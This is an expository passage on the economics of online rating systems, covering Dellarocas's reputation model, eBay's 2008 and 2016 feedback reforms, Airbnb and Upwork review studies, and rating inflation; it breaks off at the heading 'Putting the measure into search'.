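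The other threshold comes from comparing the best that an honest seller can hope for with giving up altogether. If

v/c < q_L / (q_L − q_H)²

which is about 1.23 here, the seller earns more by never making an effort and accepting the low price that follows. Effort then collapses. Dellarocas's result leaves open what happens between 1.23 and 1.27.

Both thresholds have the square of q_L − q_H in the denominator, so they rise quickly as outcomes become a poorer guide to effort. They rise because effort then adds less value and because buyers learn less about it from ratings. If careful work still failed half the time, buyers would have to value it at more than four times its cost.

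A margin above the upper threshold makes good service possible but does not guarantee it. At any margin, there is also an equilibrium in which buyers expect low effort whatever the seller's record, so they never pay more for a good record and the seller has no reason to earn one. The good-service equilibrium is also fragile, because at every point on the schedule the seller gains exactly as much from high effort as from low. Dellarocas assumes that the seller then works just as hard as buyers expect. If buyers responded slightly less strongly to the record, the seller would gain more from low effort.

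He analysed a seller with no competitors. His later article, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), found that the results hold approximately when several sellers with different records offer the same goods to many buyers.

### Paying for bad luck

Even in the best equilibrium, a careful seller in the example gets a negative on one sale in ten and loses $11.12 in future income each time. This wastes about $1.11 per sale, out of the $3.50 a seller would earn if buyers could trust them completely. The general formula for the loss per sale is q_H·c/(q_L − q_H).

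Buyers can't avoid this by forgiving bad luck, because they can't tell whether a failed delivery was due to bad luck or carelessness. If they forgave both, sellers would lose nothing by skimping. The seller's lost revenue doesn't go to anyone else, because the price falls only when the seller works less. Over many sales under the model's rules, the seller in the example has about 13 negatives out of 30 and makes a high effort on only 64% of jobs. If v were $30 instead of $15, a smaller change in effort would lower buyers' bids by the same 38 cents, and the seller would make a high effort on 93% of jobs. Raising the margin therefore keeps improving service well after it is large enough to make cooperation possible.

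### Why one rating can do the work of thirty

In Dellarocas's model, a longer record does not improve the best result a seller can reach, even though thirty ratings reveal more about the seller than one. The loss that a negative rating must cause to keep the seller honest depends on c, δ and the two failure rates, none of which changes with the length of the record. A longer record only spreads that loss over more sales.

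| Ratings on the record (N) | Fall in price per negative | Average time a negative stays | v/c needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.12 | 1 sale | 1.24 |
| 30 | $0.38 | 30 sales | 1.27 |
| 100 | $0.12 | 100 sales | 1.36 |
| 500 | $0.03 | 500 sales | 1.85 |

The last column rises because a delayed punishment matters less to the seller, so it has to be bigger in total. For a very patient seller, the difference nearly vanishes. Publishing the seller's full rating history, in order, would not help either. Dellarocas proved that no equilibrium with a full history gives the seller a higher payoff than is possible with a record of one rating.

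This result depends on several assumptions. It assumes that everyone knows the seller's costs and abilities, so ratings matter only as a threat to the seller. Real users also want to know whether a plumber is any good, and one rating is poor evidence of that. The result also requires buyers to react very strongly to ratings. With a record of only one rating, a single negative cuts the price from $13.50 to $2.38, even though everyone knows that a careful seller gets a negative on a tenth of sales. In other studies, hotel guests and furniture buyers respond far less strongly to a single review. Finally, the seller must be unable to start again under a new name, which is easier to prevent with a record of one.

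Short records have another advantage that does not depend on picking the best equilibrium. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2022) modelled a patient seller whose buyers see how many of the last K sales the seller skimped on, but not which ones. Buyers also think there is some chance that the seller always works hard. Pei found that buyers get close to the best possible service in every equilibrium if and only if K is below a certain cutoff.

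With a longer record, more buyers see a lapse, but each has less reason to act on it. Suppose the record covers fifty sales and the seller skimps on every fiftieth. Each buyer sees one lapse and estimates her own risk at about 2%. She and every other buyer still buy, so the seller can keep doing this indefinitely. If the record covered only two sales, one lapse would imply a 50% risk, and she might well stay away. Pei's proof assumes that high effort costs the seller less when buyers are trusting, which fits some trades better than others.

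Other models examine how long ratings should count. In *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, Aperjis and Johari (2010) look at platforms that show an average of recent ratings, and seek the window that makes honesty the best policy in the widest range of circumstances. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo drop the assumption that buyers know what kind of seller they face, and let sellers' hidden quality change over time. When average quality is low, keeping records forever eventually stops all trade, because buyers stop taking chances on sellers and so never find out which have improved. Deleting some records restores trade, and they find that a platform should delete good records fairly early and keep bad ones for longer.

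These results are compatible with Dellarocas's because they answer a different question. He asked how long a record must be to deter a seller when buyers already know what kind of seller they face, and found that one rating is enough. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo asked how long the record should be when buyers are still learning which sellers are good. Since real platforms face both problems, his result only weakly supports showing users a single rating, but it gives better reason to doubt that a longer record would fix weak incentives.

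### Mistakes and silence

The example has so far assumed that buyers always report accurately. Suppose instead that they press the wrong button or misjudge the outcome 10% of the time. The careful seller's share of negatives rises from 10% to 18%, and the careless seller's falls from 100% to 90%. The gap narrows from 90 points to 72, so each negative has to reduce a seller's future earnings by more, and careful sellers receive more negatives. The lower threshold rises from 1.23 to about 1.39 and the upper one from 1.27 to 1.59. A seller with v/c at 1.5, who could sustain good service when reports were accurate, is now below the upper threshold.

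Real failures at the same rates would raise the thresholds further, because they would also make effort worth less to buyers. Wrong ratings weaken only the link between effort and reward, but even in the best case they increase the loss to bad luck from $1.11 per sale to $2.50, most of the $3.50 that was available. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) fits a model to data from the French carpooling service BlaBlaCar and estimates that noisier ratings cut the effort of new drivers from ethnic minorities by 52%.

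Dellarocas compared three ways a platform can treat a sale when the buyer leaves no rating: count it as positive, count it as negative, or ignore it. Counting it as positive works best, though ignoring it works equally well if satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to leave ratings. Counting it as negative works very badly when many satisfied buyers don't leave ratings. If half of them don't, the example seller would lose about $12 per sale to undeserved negatives, several times the profit from a sale.

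Under the best policy, the upper threshold is divided by the share of unhappy buyers who report. If half of them do, it doubles from 1.27 to 2.54, and buyers have to value a $10 effort at more than $25. The threshold rises because sellers who cheat now avoid half of their negatives, so the penalty for each one has to double. Sellers with enough margin to absorb the larger penalty are no worse off, because careful sellers also avoid half of their unlucky negatives. Missing complaints therefore stop ratings from working for some thin-margin trades but don't affect the others.

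When Dellarocas wrote, eBay ignored unrated sales, and he recommended giving the seller a positive rating by default. eBay's British site now does roughly that for tracked orders. The tracking matters because it provides evidence about the delivery that the buyer's silence does not.

Dellarocas also applied the model to eBay as it was then. He assumed that high effort fails 1% of the time, that low effort succeeds 1% of the time, and that half of all buyers leave a rating. With a record of thirty and v/c at 2.15, just above the threshold, he calculated that 0.98% of ratings would be negative. An earlier study of 36,233 eBay sales had found that fewer than 1% of buyers' ratings were negative or neutral. Some economists had taken such figures as a sign that the system conveyed little information. Dellarocas argued that complaints would also be this rare if the threat of a bad rating was working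 and gave most buyers nothing to complain about. The match doesn't prove his explanation, because he chose the failure rates by judgement and buyers who were too nervous to complain would produce the same number. He did not rule out that sellers' retaliation was keeping some buyers quiet.

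## Do providers work harder when ratings become more accurate?

Before May 2008, an eBay buyer who gave a seller a bad rating risked getting one in return. Each side could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and sellers often waited for the buyer to go first. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, used eBay's own records of electronics sales and found that when a buyer left a negative or neutral rating first, the seller gave one back 37% of the time, compared with 0.04% after a positive rating. This mattered to buyers because many of them also sold things on eBay, which combined a member's ratings as buyer and as seller in one score.

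eBay announced in January 2008 that fear of retaliation had become the biggest problem with its feedback system. From May, sellers could give buyers a positive rating or none at all. Complaining became safer, while sellers' goods and costs stayed as they were. In Dellarocas's model, the margin a seller needs before careful work pays falls as more unhappy buyers report, so some sellers who had gained by skimping should now have gained by taking care. Two teams of economists tested whether sellers did take more care. Both found that service improved, but they disagree about how much of the improvement came from effort.

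### An anonymous yardstick

Sellers' ordinary ratings alone cannot show whether sellers work harder, because more honest complaints can lower a seller's ratings even as the service improves. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) therefore used a separate set of ratings. Since May 2007, buyers had also been able to give sellers one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only a twelve-month average, and only for sellers with at least ten such ratings, so sellers could not tell which buyer had given which rating. Buyers could therefore be honest in their star ratings both before and after May 2008.

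Klein and colleagues collected ratings from July 2006 to July 2009 for 3,000 users in each of five categories on eBay's American site (laptops, music players, model trains, trading cards, and food and wine). For a year after the change, each published average mixed stars left before and after it, so they estimated the jump by relating each seller's average to the share of stars left since the change. They tracked each seller separately, so the departure of bad sellers could not by itself raise the estimate.

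| Sellers | Average stars before May 2008 | Rise after the change |
|---|---|---|
| All with a published average | 4.706 | 0.058 |
| Below the median (4.75) in May 2008 | 4.591 | 0.090 |
| At or above the median | 4.814 | 0.032 |

A rise of 0.058 is equivalent to one buyer in seventeen giving an extra star. eBay scores are so close together that this small rise moved the average seller from about the 40th percentile of the old distribution to the 60th. The weaker sellers improved most. This held even when Klein and colleagues sorted sellers by their scores in August 2007, so the gain was not just a recovery from a bad spell before the change.

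Changes in ordinary ratings were also consistent with sellers reacting. Among members who mostly sold, the share of positive ratings fell by about 0.7 percentage points right after the change and then rose. Klein and colleagues think buyers first reported sellers' old habits honestly, and sellers then dropped those habits.

The monthly rate at which sellers left eBay was about 1.2% at the time of the change and barely moved afterwards. The estimated change in that rate has a wide margin of error and is consistent with a rise of about a third. Sellers below the median were more likely to leave, with 33% gone by May 2009, against 18% of the rest. Klein and colleagues still conclude that the change worked mainly by reducing moral hazard. They plausibly argue that sellers would improve instead of leaving, because they could answer messages and send parcels without spending much. In 470 complaints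 from before the change, buyers most often mentioned poor communication (43%) and items that never arrived (38%), followed by items in poor condition (18%).

The conclusion depends on the assumption that a given standard of service earned the same stars before and after May 2008. eBay printed a description beside each star (four stars for shipping speed meant "quickly"), which helps to keep the scale steady. Average stars hardly rose in the year before the change, which is evidence against a general drift towards generosity. Buyers also left slightly more star ratings per ordinary rating after the change. This ratio should have fallen if the average rose without any better service because unhappy buyers stopped using the anonymous stars once they could complain openly. This check would still miss buyers who kept giving stars but rated more generously, perhaps because sellers no longer retaliated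 with bad ratings.

Hui and colleagues have some evidence that does not depend on star ratings. After the change, buyers opened 17% fewer disputes and were about 5 percentage points more likely to buy again within six months. But neither team had a comparable market without the new rule, so neither can fully rule out other causes. eBay made other changes in 2008, including to its discounts for large sellers, and the economy was in recession.

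### Leaving, shrinking and improving

Hui and colleagues attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to reduced adverse selection and the rest to effort. They count a shift in sales from bad sellers to good ones as reduced adverse selection, even if the bad sellers never leave. This matters on eBay because people who stop selling for a living often return to sell the occasional item, such as an old phone, and a simple test for exit would count them as still in business.

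Their method starts from the share of all sales that go wrong. This share depends on how often each seller fails and on how much of the market each seller has, and both can change. They illustrate it with a market of two sellers:

| | Careless seller | Careful seller | Sales that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% of sales, 10% fail | 60% of sales, 5% fail | 7.0% |
| After | 20% of sales, 10% fail | 80% of sales, 1% fail | 2.8% |

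Failures fall by 4.2 points. If only the sellers' failure rates had changed, failures would have fallen by 2.4 points, which attributes 57% of the fall to effort and 43% to the shift in sales between sellers. If only their market shares had changed, failures would have fallen by 1 point, which attributes 24% to the shift and 76% to effort. Both splits are equally valid, which is one reason the published figure is a range.

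For the same two sellers, Klein and colleagues would instead find that nobody left and that the careful seller got better, and they would attribute the whole improvement to effort. Their estimate follows each seller separately, so sales that move from one seller to another do not affect it.

The range also arises because the answer depends on the measure of quality. Comparing the three months before the change with the three months after, Hui and colleagues estimate that the shift in sales accounts for 75% to 77% of the fall in one- and two-star ratings, 60% to 70% of the fall in complaints, and 49% to 60% of the fall in negative and neutral ratings.

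Hui and colleagues also object to Klein and colleagues' sample, which includes only people already selling in May 2007. Sellers who have lasted a year are less likely than newcomers to give up, so the sample could hide a rise in exits. Hui and colleagues found a rise in their own data, but its size ranged from 1.6% to 16.5% depending on how many months without a sale counted as leaving. When they applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, the shift in sales still accounted for 48% to 58% of the improvement.

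Klein and colleagues had looked for sellers shrinking as well as leaving, by counting the star ratings each seller received, and found no change in the trend in May 2008. The weaker half of sellers was losing share to the stronger half, but at least as fast before that date as after it. Hui and colleagues' simplest calculation assumes that market shares would have stayed the same without the new rule, so it counts any drift already under way as an effect of the rule. To correct for this, Hui and colleagues predicted each seller's sales and quality from the previous twelve months and measured the change against that prediction. The shift in sales then accounted for more than 60% of the improvement on every measure, so existing drift does not seem to explain their result.

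A reasonable estimate is therefore that effort accounted for between a quarter and a half of the improvement on eBay in 2008. This may be a little low, because a seller who improves tends to win more sales, and the method can count those extra sales as reduced adverse selection. Hui and colleagues also found that the shift in sales mattered more in the first month than over three months. They suggest that buyers responded immediately, while sellers needed time to improve.

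The arithmetic also makes the two effects look more separate than they are. The risk of losing customers to better sellers gives a seller a reason to work harder. If bad sellers had not lost business after May 2008, the remaining sellers would have had little to fear.

### Effort in the laboratory

Nobody sees effort directly on eBay, but in a laboratory the experimenter sees every decision. Nobody can leave the laboratory market either, so any improvement must come from changes in participants' conduct. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, had 144 Penn State students play a version of the trust game for 30 rounds. Buyer and seller each started a round with 35 cents. The buyer could spend this money on an item they valued at 50 cents, and the seller then chose whether to spend 20 cents to supply it. An honest sale left both with 50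 cents. If the seller kept the money without supplying the item, the seller ended with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing. In the terms used for platforms, b is 35 and c is 20, so effort costs 57% of revenue.

Each student took part in one of three markets, as a buyer in half the rounds and a seller in the other half. In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice or knew anything about the seller's past. The feedback market paired people the same way, but buyers saw every shipping decision the seller had made. In the partners market, the same two people dealt with each other in every round.

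| Market | Buyers who bought | Sales completed, relative to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 1 |
| Feedback | 56% | 2.8 |
| Partners | 83% | 5.0 |

Completed sales rose faster than purchases because sellers also behaved better. Strangers shipped about 36% of orders, and the table's figures imply that sellers with a visible record shipped roughly 70%. Much of this better behavior was self-interested, since trade in the feedback and partners markets held steady until it collapsed in the last two rounds, when students were selling for the last time. Some students shipped even then, and some strangers shipped throughout, so a minority kept their word without any incentive. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, concluded that such honesty is not enough to sustain trade without a feedback system.

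In theory, the feedback market should have done as well as the partners market, because buyers had equally good information about sellers in both. Bolton and colleagues explain that it did worse because the first purchase from a seller with no record mostly helped later buyers. Buyers in the feedback market ended up with an average of 31 cents when they bought from an untested seller, compared with 35 when they didn't buy and 40 when they bought from a seller who had shipped the previous order. Buyers with a fixed partner kept the benefit of testing the seller, and 93% of them trusted an untested seller, compared with 77% in the feedback market.

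Cheating by some sellers also hurt honest ones. In the feedback market, buyers whose own last purchase had arrived were 11 percentage points more likely than average to buy from a seller who had shipped the previous order. For buyers who had just been cheated by a different seller, the same good record raised the chance by only 2 points. A good record therefore brings a seller fewer extra sales in a market where cheating is common, even if every rating is correct.

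Feedback in this experiment was automatic, complete and true, so the results compare perfect information with none. Platforms usually move from one imperfect system to another, as eBay did in 2008. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels later studied the problem that eBay had tried to fix. They describe how sellers retaliate against negative reviews to protect their reputations, which leads buyers to withhold such reviews, and how the resulting bias makes the market less efficient.

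### A badge for conduct

Ratings also become a better guide to effort if the platform bases them on what sellers do rather than on buyers' opinions. In February 2016 eBay did this with its Top Rated Seller badge. Until then, a seller lost the badge if more than 2% of sales had a defect, which included negative and neutral feedback, low stars for description or shipping time, buyers' claims, and sales the seller cancelled. Afterwards, only cancellations and unresolved claims in which eBay found the seller at fault counted as defects, and the limit fell to 0.5%. A separate limit of 5% applied to late deliveries, which eBay judged mainly from parcel tracking.

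Under the old rule, a seller with 100 sales, the minimum for the badge, could do everything right and still break the 2% complaint limit by chance. If 1% of buyers complain regardless, this happens about 8% of the time. In a category where 3% complain regardless, it happens 58% of the time. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, model what happens when a platform removes this kind of noise. In their model, a seller gets the badge if effort plus luck reaches a fixed level. With less luck involved, an extra hour of work improves the chances of a seller just short of that level by more than before, which encourages effort. But a seller comfortably above the level no longer needs a safety margin and can ease off. Total effort could therefore rise or fall.

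The data cover 380,978 established sellers from October 2014 to August 2016. All of them listed items before eBay announced the new rule, between the announcement and the rule's start, and after it took effect, so the results don't reflect sellers leaving eBay. Within six months, sellers had improved on the measures that counted towards the new badge. Those just below the new limits when eBay announced them improved much more than those just above.

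But Hui, Jin and Liu found no systematic change in the measures eBay had dropped from the badge: the share of items buyers said were not as described, the share not received, and the share of positive feedback. Sellers seem to have worked harder on what eBay counted, and buyers do not seem to have noticed much difference. The raw monthly averages are also less clear than the main finding. Unresolved claims and cancellations show no obvious overall change, and late deliveries may already have been falling before the announcement.

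The badge brought sellers a modest reward. Hui, Jin and Liu compared sales of identical products in the same week and found that badged sellers got prices 1.5% higher before the change and 1.8% higher after it. Sellers also received a 10% discount on eBay's commission for listings that displayed the badge. For a seller whose effort costs a third of the price, this is a small reward per sale, though it comes on every sale for as long as the seller keeps the badge.

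### What a good record earns

Many studies have estimated how much more eBay buyers pay a seller with a good record. The estimates vary widely, partly because sellers with long records also tend to write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by using a single seller. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, had positive feedback from more than 2,000 buyers and one negative rating. He prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose one lot from each pair to sell under his own name, selling the other under one of seven new names with no record.

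The established seller sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more when he used his own name, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

This premium measures what buyers expected, not whether reputation makes sellers work harder. Swanson packed and posted everything with the same care under every name, so buyers paid 8.1% more for identical service. Effort also depends on how much of the premium a seller would lose through one careless sale, and on how much they would save by taking less care.

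Resnick and colleagues partly tested that loss. They bought lots from three of the new sellers, left them one or two negative ratings, and then had Swanson sell another 35 matched pairs. The negative ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay, though so small a sample could have revealed only a large effect. Buyers had good reason to react. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a negative or neutral rating on 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers with one previous complaint. If buyers ignore the difference, a new seller who skimps once loses very little, even if a record of 2,000 sales is valuable.

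Researchers have run similar experiments on paid work. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, employers post small online tasks, and workers bear the risk because an employer can keep the finished work and refuse to pay for it. Honest payment by an employer is therefore the equivalent of high effort by a seller. The site had no ratings for employers, so workers wrote their own on an independent site called Turkopticon.

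Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, created 36 employer accounts that offered otherwise identical jobs. They gave a third of the accounts 8 to 12 good reviews, another third 8 to 12 bad reviews, and the rest none. Accounts with good reviews attracted workers about 50% faster than those without reviews and 100% faster than those with bad ones. To recruit as fast as a well-reviewed employer, an unreviewed one would have needed to pay about twice as much, and a badly reviewed one almost three times as much.

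The researchers then checked whether the reviews on Turkopticon were accurate. One assistant picked tasks from employers with good, bad and no reputations, and another did the work without knowing which was which. Advertised pay was the same on average, but hourly earnings were 40% higher with well-rated employers, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. Workers also relied on the reviews. When Turkopticon's servers crashed, little-known employers with good ratings saw a sharp drop in workers, while badly rated employers were largely unaffected.

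Benson and colleagues' model connects these results to an employer's decision to pay. Let y be what a piece of work is worth to the employer, w the promised wage, and p the share of workers who see the reviews. An employer whom nobody knows except through reviews does better by paying as long as

p(y − w) / (1 − δ) ≥ y

The left side is the profit from all the current and future workers a good record will attract, and the right side is the gain from taking one piece of work without paying. The researchers estimate that about 55% of job seekers used Turkopticon. With δ at 0.9, an employer would then need to keep at least 18% of the work's value to have a reason to pay. If every worker saw the reviews, 10% would be enough. Wider use of ratings should therefore make honest payment worthwhile for employers with thinner margins, as more frequent reporting does for eBay's sellers.

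Nobody has yet observed employers on Mechanical Turk treating workers better because of reviews. The well-rated employers did treat workers better, but they might have done so anyway, and the researchers ran their own accounts the same way whatever the accounts' reputation. To show that ratings raise effort, a study has to change what users can see, follow the same providers through the change, and judge their conduct by something other than users' opinions. The studies of eBay's 2008 change followed sellers through it but had to judge service mostly by what buyers reported. eBay's tracking data avoided that problem in 2016, but the change studied then was to a badge, not to the ratings. The laboratory experiment came closest, because the experimenters saw every decision and nobody could leave. But it compared markets made up of different students, and each decision a seller made had 20 cents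 at stake.

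## Why are almost all ratings high, and can better ranking make up for it?

eBay's change of 2008 made complaining safer, but negative ratings stayed rare. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, followed 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011 and looked up the records of the sellers they bought from. The average seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller 100%. A score of 98% sounds excellent, but it put a seller around the bottom tenth.

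Buyers were less happy than these scores suggest. In October 2011 they left negative feedback on 0.39% of more than 44 million American sales, but they opened disputes, which take much more effort, over more than 1%. At least three in five disputes therefore led to no negative rating. Over 3.3% of the messages buyers sent after a sale contained language that pointed to a bad experience.

Airbnb's scores are also concentrated near the top. Decker (2022), in *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?*, reports that more than 71% of its American listings displayed the full five stars in 2019. Some providers fake praise, and Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin argue that a platform can profit from lenient ratings. But ordinary users would push scores towards the top even without fake praise or lenient platforms.

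### Unhappy users who stay silent

About 65% of eBay's buyers leave feedback. Evidence from Airbnb suggests that users who don't leave reviews are less satisfied than those who do, and if the same is true on eBay, its average ratings are too high. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, describe an experiment on guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. Airbnb offered half of them a $25 coupon for a review. The offer raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (2015), an earlier draft on Airbnb's experiments by Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, put the fall at 2.1 points. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but both estimates imply that the missing reviews were worse than the ones Airbnb already had.

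Paying for the missing reviews did not help much. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses a later experiment in which Airbnb offered guests coupons to review listings that had no reviews yet. The paid reviews were more negative than the voluntary ones, but they did not lead guests to better-suited homes. The paper attributes this to the paid reviews being less closely linked to quality.

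### Fear of retaliation

eBay's sellers can no longer give a buyer a bad rating, but they have other ways to hit back. Nosko and Tadelis mention one seller who telephoned a buyer with threats after negative feedback, and another who sued.

On Airbnb, hosts and guests rate each other. Until 2014 the site published each review as soon as it arrived, so a host could retaliate against a guest who complained first. In May 2014 Airbnb began an experiment in which some users saw no review until both sides had written one or the time limit had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that the share of guests' ratings with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. Holtz and Fradkin add that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer use them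 to punish a host's lukewarm review.

People did behave strategically, but fear of retaliation explains only about one percentage point of the 74% share of five-star ratings. Fradkin and colleagues also did not find that the new rule reduced adverse selection.

### Reluctance to harm a person

Users also hold back criticism when nobody can retaliate. In *Reputation Inflation* (2020), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online labour market, which Holtz and Fradkin identify as Upwork, where the users are employers and the providers are workers. In 2014 the platform began asking employers privately, alongside the usual public rating, whether they would hire the worker again. It promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers.

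When asked privately whether they would rehire a worker, about 15% of employers answered "definitely not" or "probably not", while fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less in the same period. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost no employers praised a worker in private but rated them poorly in public.

Fear could still explain this gap, since an angry worker can complain or refuse further cooperation. A change in March 2015 helps separate fear from guilt. The platform started publishing each worker's average private score, updating it only after every five new ratings so that workers could not tell who had given which. Employers remained nearly anonymous, but workers could now lose jobs because of their answers. Private scores began rising at once, while the tone of employers' written comments hardly changed.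 Relative to that tone, scores rose by an average of 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and the difference kept growing.

Employers rated workers more generously once their ratings had consequences. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to hurt the worker, but also raise the possibility that workers started telling employers how much the private score mattered.

Airbnb guests seem to rate more generously when they know the host. In *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, Fradkin and colleagues studied hosts who sometimes let a room and sometimes the entire home. Among guests who privately did not recommend the place, those who had rented only a room were more likely to give it four or five stars than those who had rented the entire home. One guest who wrote no review explained in a survey that "we didn't want to have any bad feelings".

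### What counts as acceptable keeps rising

Sympathy explains why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. On the labour market, the average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score grew from 33% to 85%. Filippas and colleagues found rising scores in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals and one for renting equipment or similar goods.

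Ratings may have risen because workers improved. To test this, the researchers trained a program on early comments to predict an employer's star rating from the written comment, then used it to estimate how many stars later comments would once have earned. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars to 4.86 over the ten years to early 2016, but the program predicted only 4.25 from the comments. By that estimate, about two thirds of the rise was inflation. Ratings accompanying the same phrase also rose. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If comments have also become more flattering, inflation accounts for an even larger share of the rise.

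Filippas and colleagues explain the rise in ratings as self-reinforcing. When many workers have four stars, a four does little damage. Once most have five, a four marks a worker as below average, so a considerate employer who would have given four gives five instead. This makes fours rarer and even more damaging.

They also build a simple model of the employer's choice. An employer gets some satisfaction, b, from telling the truth, apart from any revenue from the job. A bad rating lowers the worker's next pay, and the employer feels a fraction of that loss. The employer tells the truth only if b is larger than the part of the loss they feel. This may be why restaurant reviews on Yelp vary more than ratings of drivers and hosts, because diners feel little for a business and may enjoy being known for candour.

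The model also helps show how inflation affects the reward for good work. Suppose half the workers succeed on 80% of jobs and the other half on 20%. A successful job is worth $100 to the employer, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce, based only on the worker's last rating. All successes get a good rating, but only some employers report failures.

| Employers who report a failure honestly | Next pay after a good rating | Next pay after a bad rating | Average loss to a worker from one failed job |
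|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $68 | $32 | $36 |
| 50% | $56 | $32 | $12 |
| 10% | $51 | $32 | $1.90 |

Workers in the model have fixed abilities, but the last column shows roughly what a worker who could choose how hard to work would lose by skimping. Inflation lowers this loss because fewer failures lead to a bad rating, and because a good rating raises pay by less when so many poor workers have one. When half of employers don't report failures, the loss falls by two thirds. The model has only two possible ratings, though, so it can't reproduce the ratchet itself, which requires a scale on which the meaning of four stars can change.

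New reviewers learn a platform's rating standard from other people. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study that draws partly on interviews with Airbnb users, describes reviewers as passing through newcomer, inflator and veteran phases. Newcomers inflate less because they have not yet picked up the community's habits. A growing platform may therefore get its most candid ratings from newcomers, who know the least about how others will read them.

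Defining each rating in words seems to slow inflation. In an experiment on an online labour market, *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) compared the usual numeric scale with scales of verbal descriptions, weighted towards praise so that the top answer was hard to earn. The numeric ratings clustered at the top as usual, while no verbal scale had more than 35.8% of answers in its highest category. The verbal ratings did not inflate during the experiment, but it was too short to show whether words hold their meaning for a decade. *Two is better than one* (2026) proposes using different scales together, such as one that separates poor work from adequate work and another that picks out the best. Filippas and colleagues doubt that a higher ceiling or extra categories would do more than delay inflation.

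### Have the bad providers simply left?

High ratings could also be a sign that the rating system works. If a slightly lower score drives a bad seller out of business, the sellers who remain deserve their 99% scores. Dellarocas similarly argued that complaints on eBay would be rare if the threat of a bad rating deterred bad service.

Nosko and Tadelis reject this explanation for eBay. Their best evidence is the disputes, which show that bad sales were still happening in 2011 and that buyers were reporting them to eBay and the sellers but not to other buyers. In the labour market, workers on their first contract have not had time to be driven out, yet their ratings also rose over the years, much as everyone else's did.

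Evidence from Airbnb gives the optimistic view more support. In the 2015 draft, 97% of guests who left a review also recommended the place in an anonymous answer that Airbnb did not display. Only 6% of those who did not recommend it gave five stars. Most high ratings on Airbnb seem to reflect stays that guests enjoyed. But Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 56% of bad experiences were never mentioned in a review's text, mainly because many guests wrote no review and those who did tended to have had better stays.

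Ratings can be high both because most service is good and because users don't report bad experiences. If 97% of stays on a platform go well, ratings will be high even if users report perfectly. But the ratings have to reveal the other 3%, and those are the stays that go unreported. Providers' incentive to work hard depends less on their average rating than on what happens after a bad job.

### Counting silence against the seller

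Nosko and Tadelis looked for a measure that would reflect unreported disappointment. They reasoned that buyers are more likely to leave no rating after a poor experience, so a seller with many unrated sales is probably worse than one with few. Their "effective percent positive" therefore divides positive ratings by all sales, whereas eBay's published percentage divides them by all ratings.

They illustrate it with two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative:

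| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 150 |
| Sales without feedback | 20 | 50 |
| Percentage that eBay shows | 99% | 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 83% | 66% |

Buyers see two identical sellers, and eBay does not display the number of sales, so they can't work out the difference themselves.

The new measure spreads sellers out. Its mean was 64% and its median 67%, and its correlation with the published percentage was only 0.2. Only 3.39% of sales in the data ended in a negative rating, a dispute or low stars, so most buyers who left no rating were probably content, and a score of 64% does not mean that a third of sales went wrong. The measure works as long as disappointed buyers leave no rating more often than happy ones do. Nosko and Tadelis checked this by comparing sellers with similar published scores, prices and types of goods, and found that those who scored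 higher on the new measure had fewer bad sales.

Buyers' later behaviour also fits. Buyers whose seller was in the top quarter by effective score were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days than those whose seller was in the bottom quarter. The difference was largest around a buyer's third purchase and shrank to almost nothing for people with over a thousand purchases. Nosko and Tadelis interpret this as learning, with new buyers taking one bad seller as evidence about eBay as a whole and experienced buyers taking it as bad luck.

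In the same comparison, the share of buyers who returned to the same seller differed by only about 2 points. A seller who disappoints a newcomer therefore bears only part of the resulting loss, because the newcomer also stops buying from every other seller on the site. This weakens the seller's incentive to provide good service. If the newcomer leaves without giving feedback, the seller's public record doesn't get worse either. Nosko and Tadelis call the harm that one seller's conduct does to the others a reputational externality.

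### Putting the measure into search

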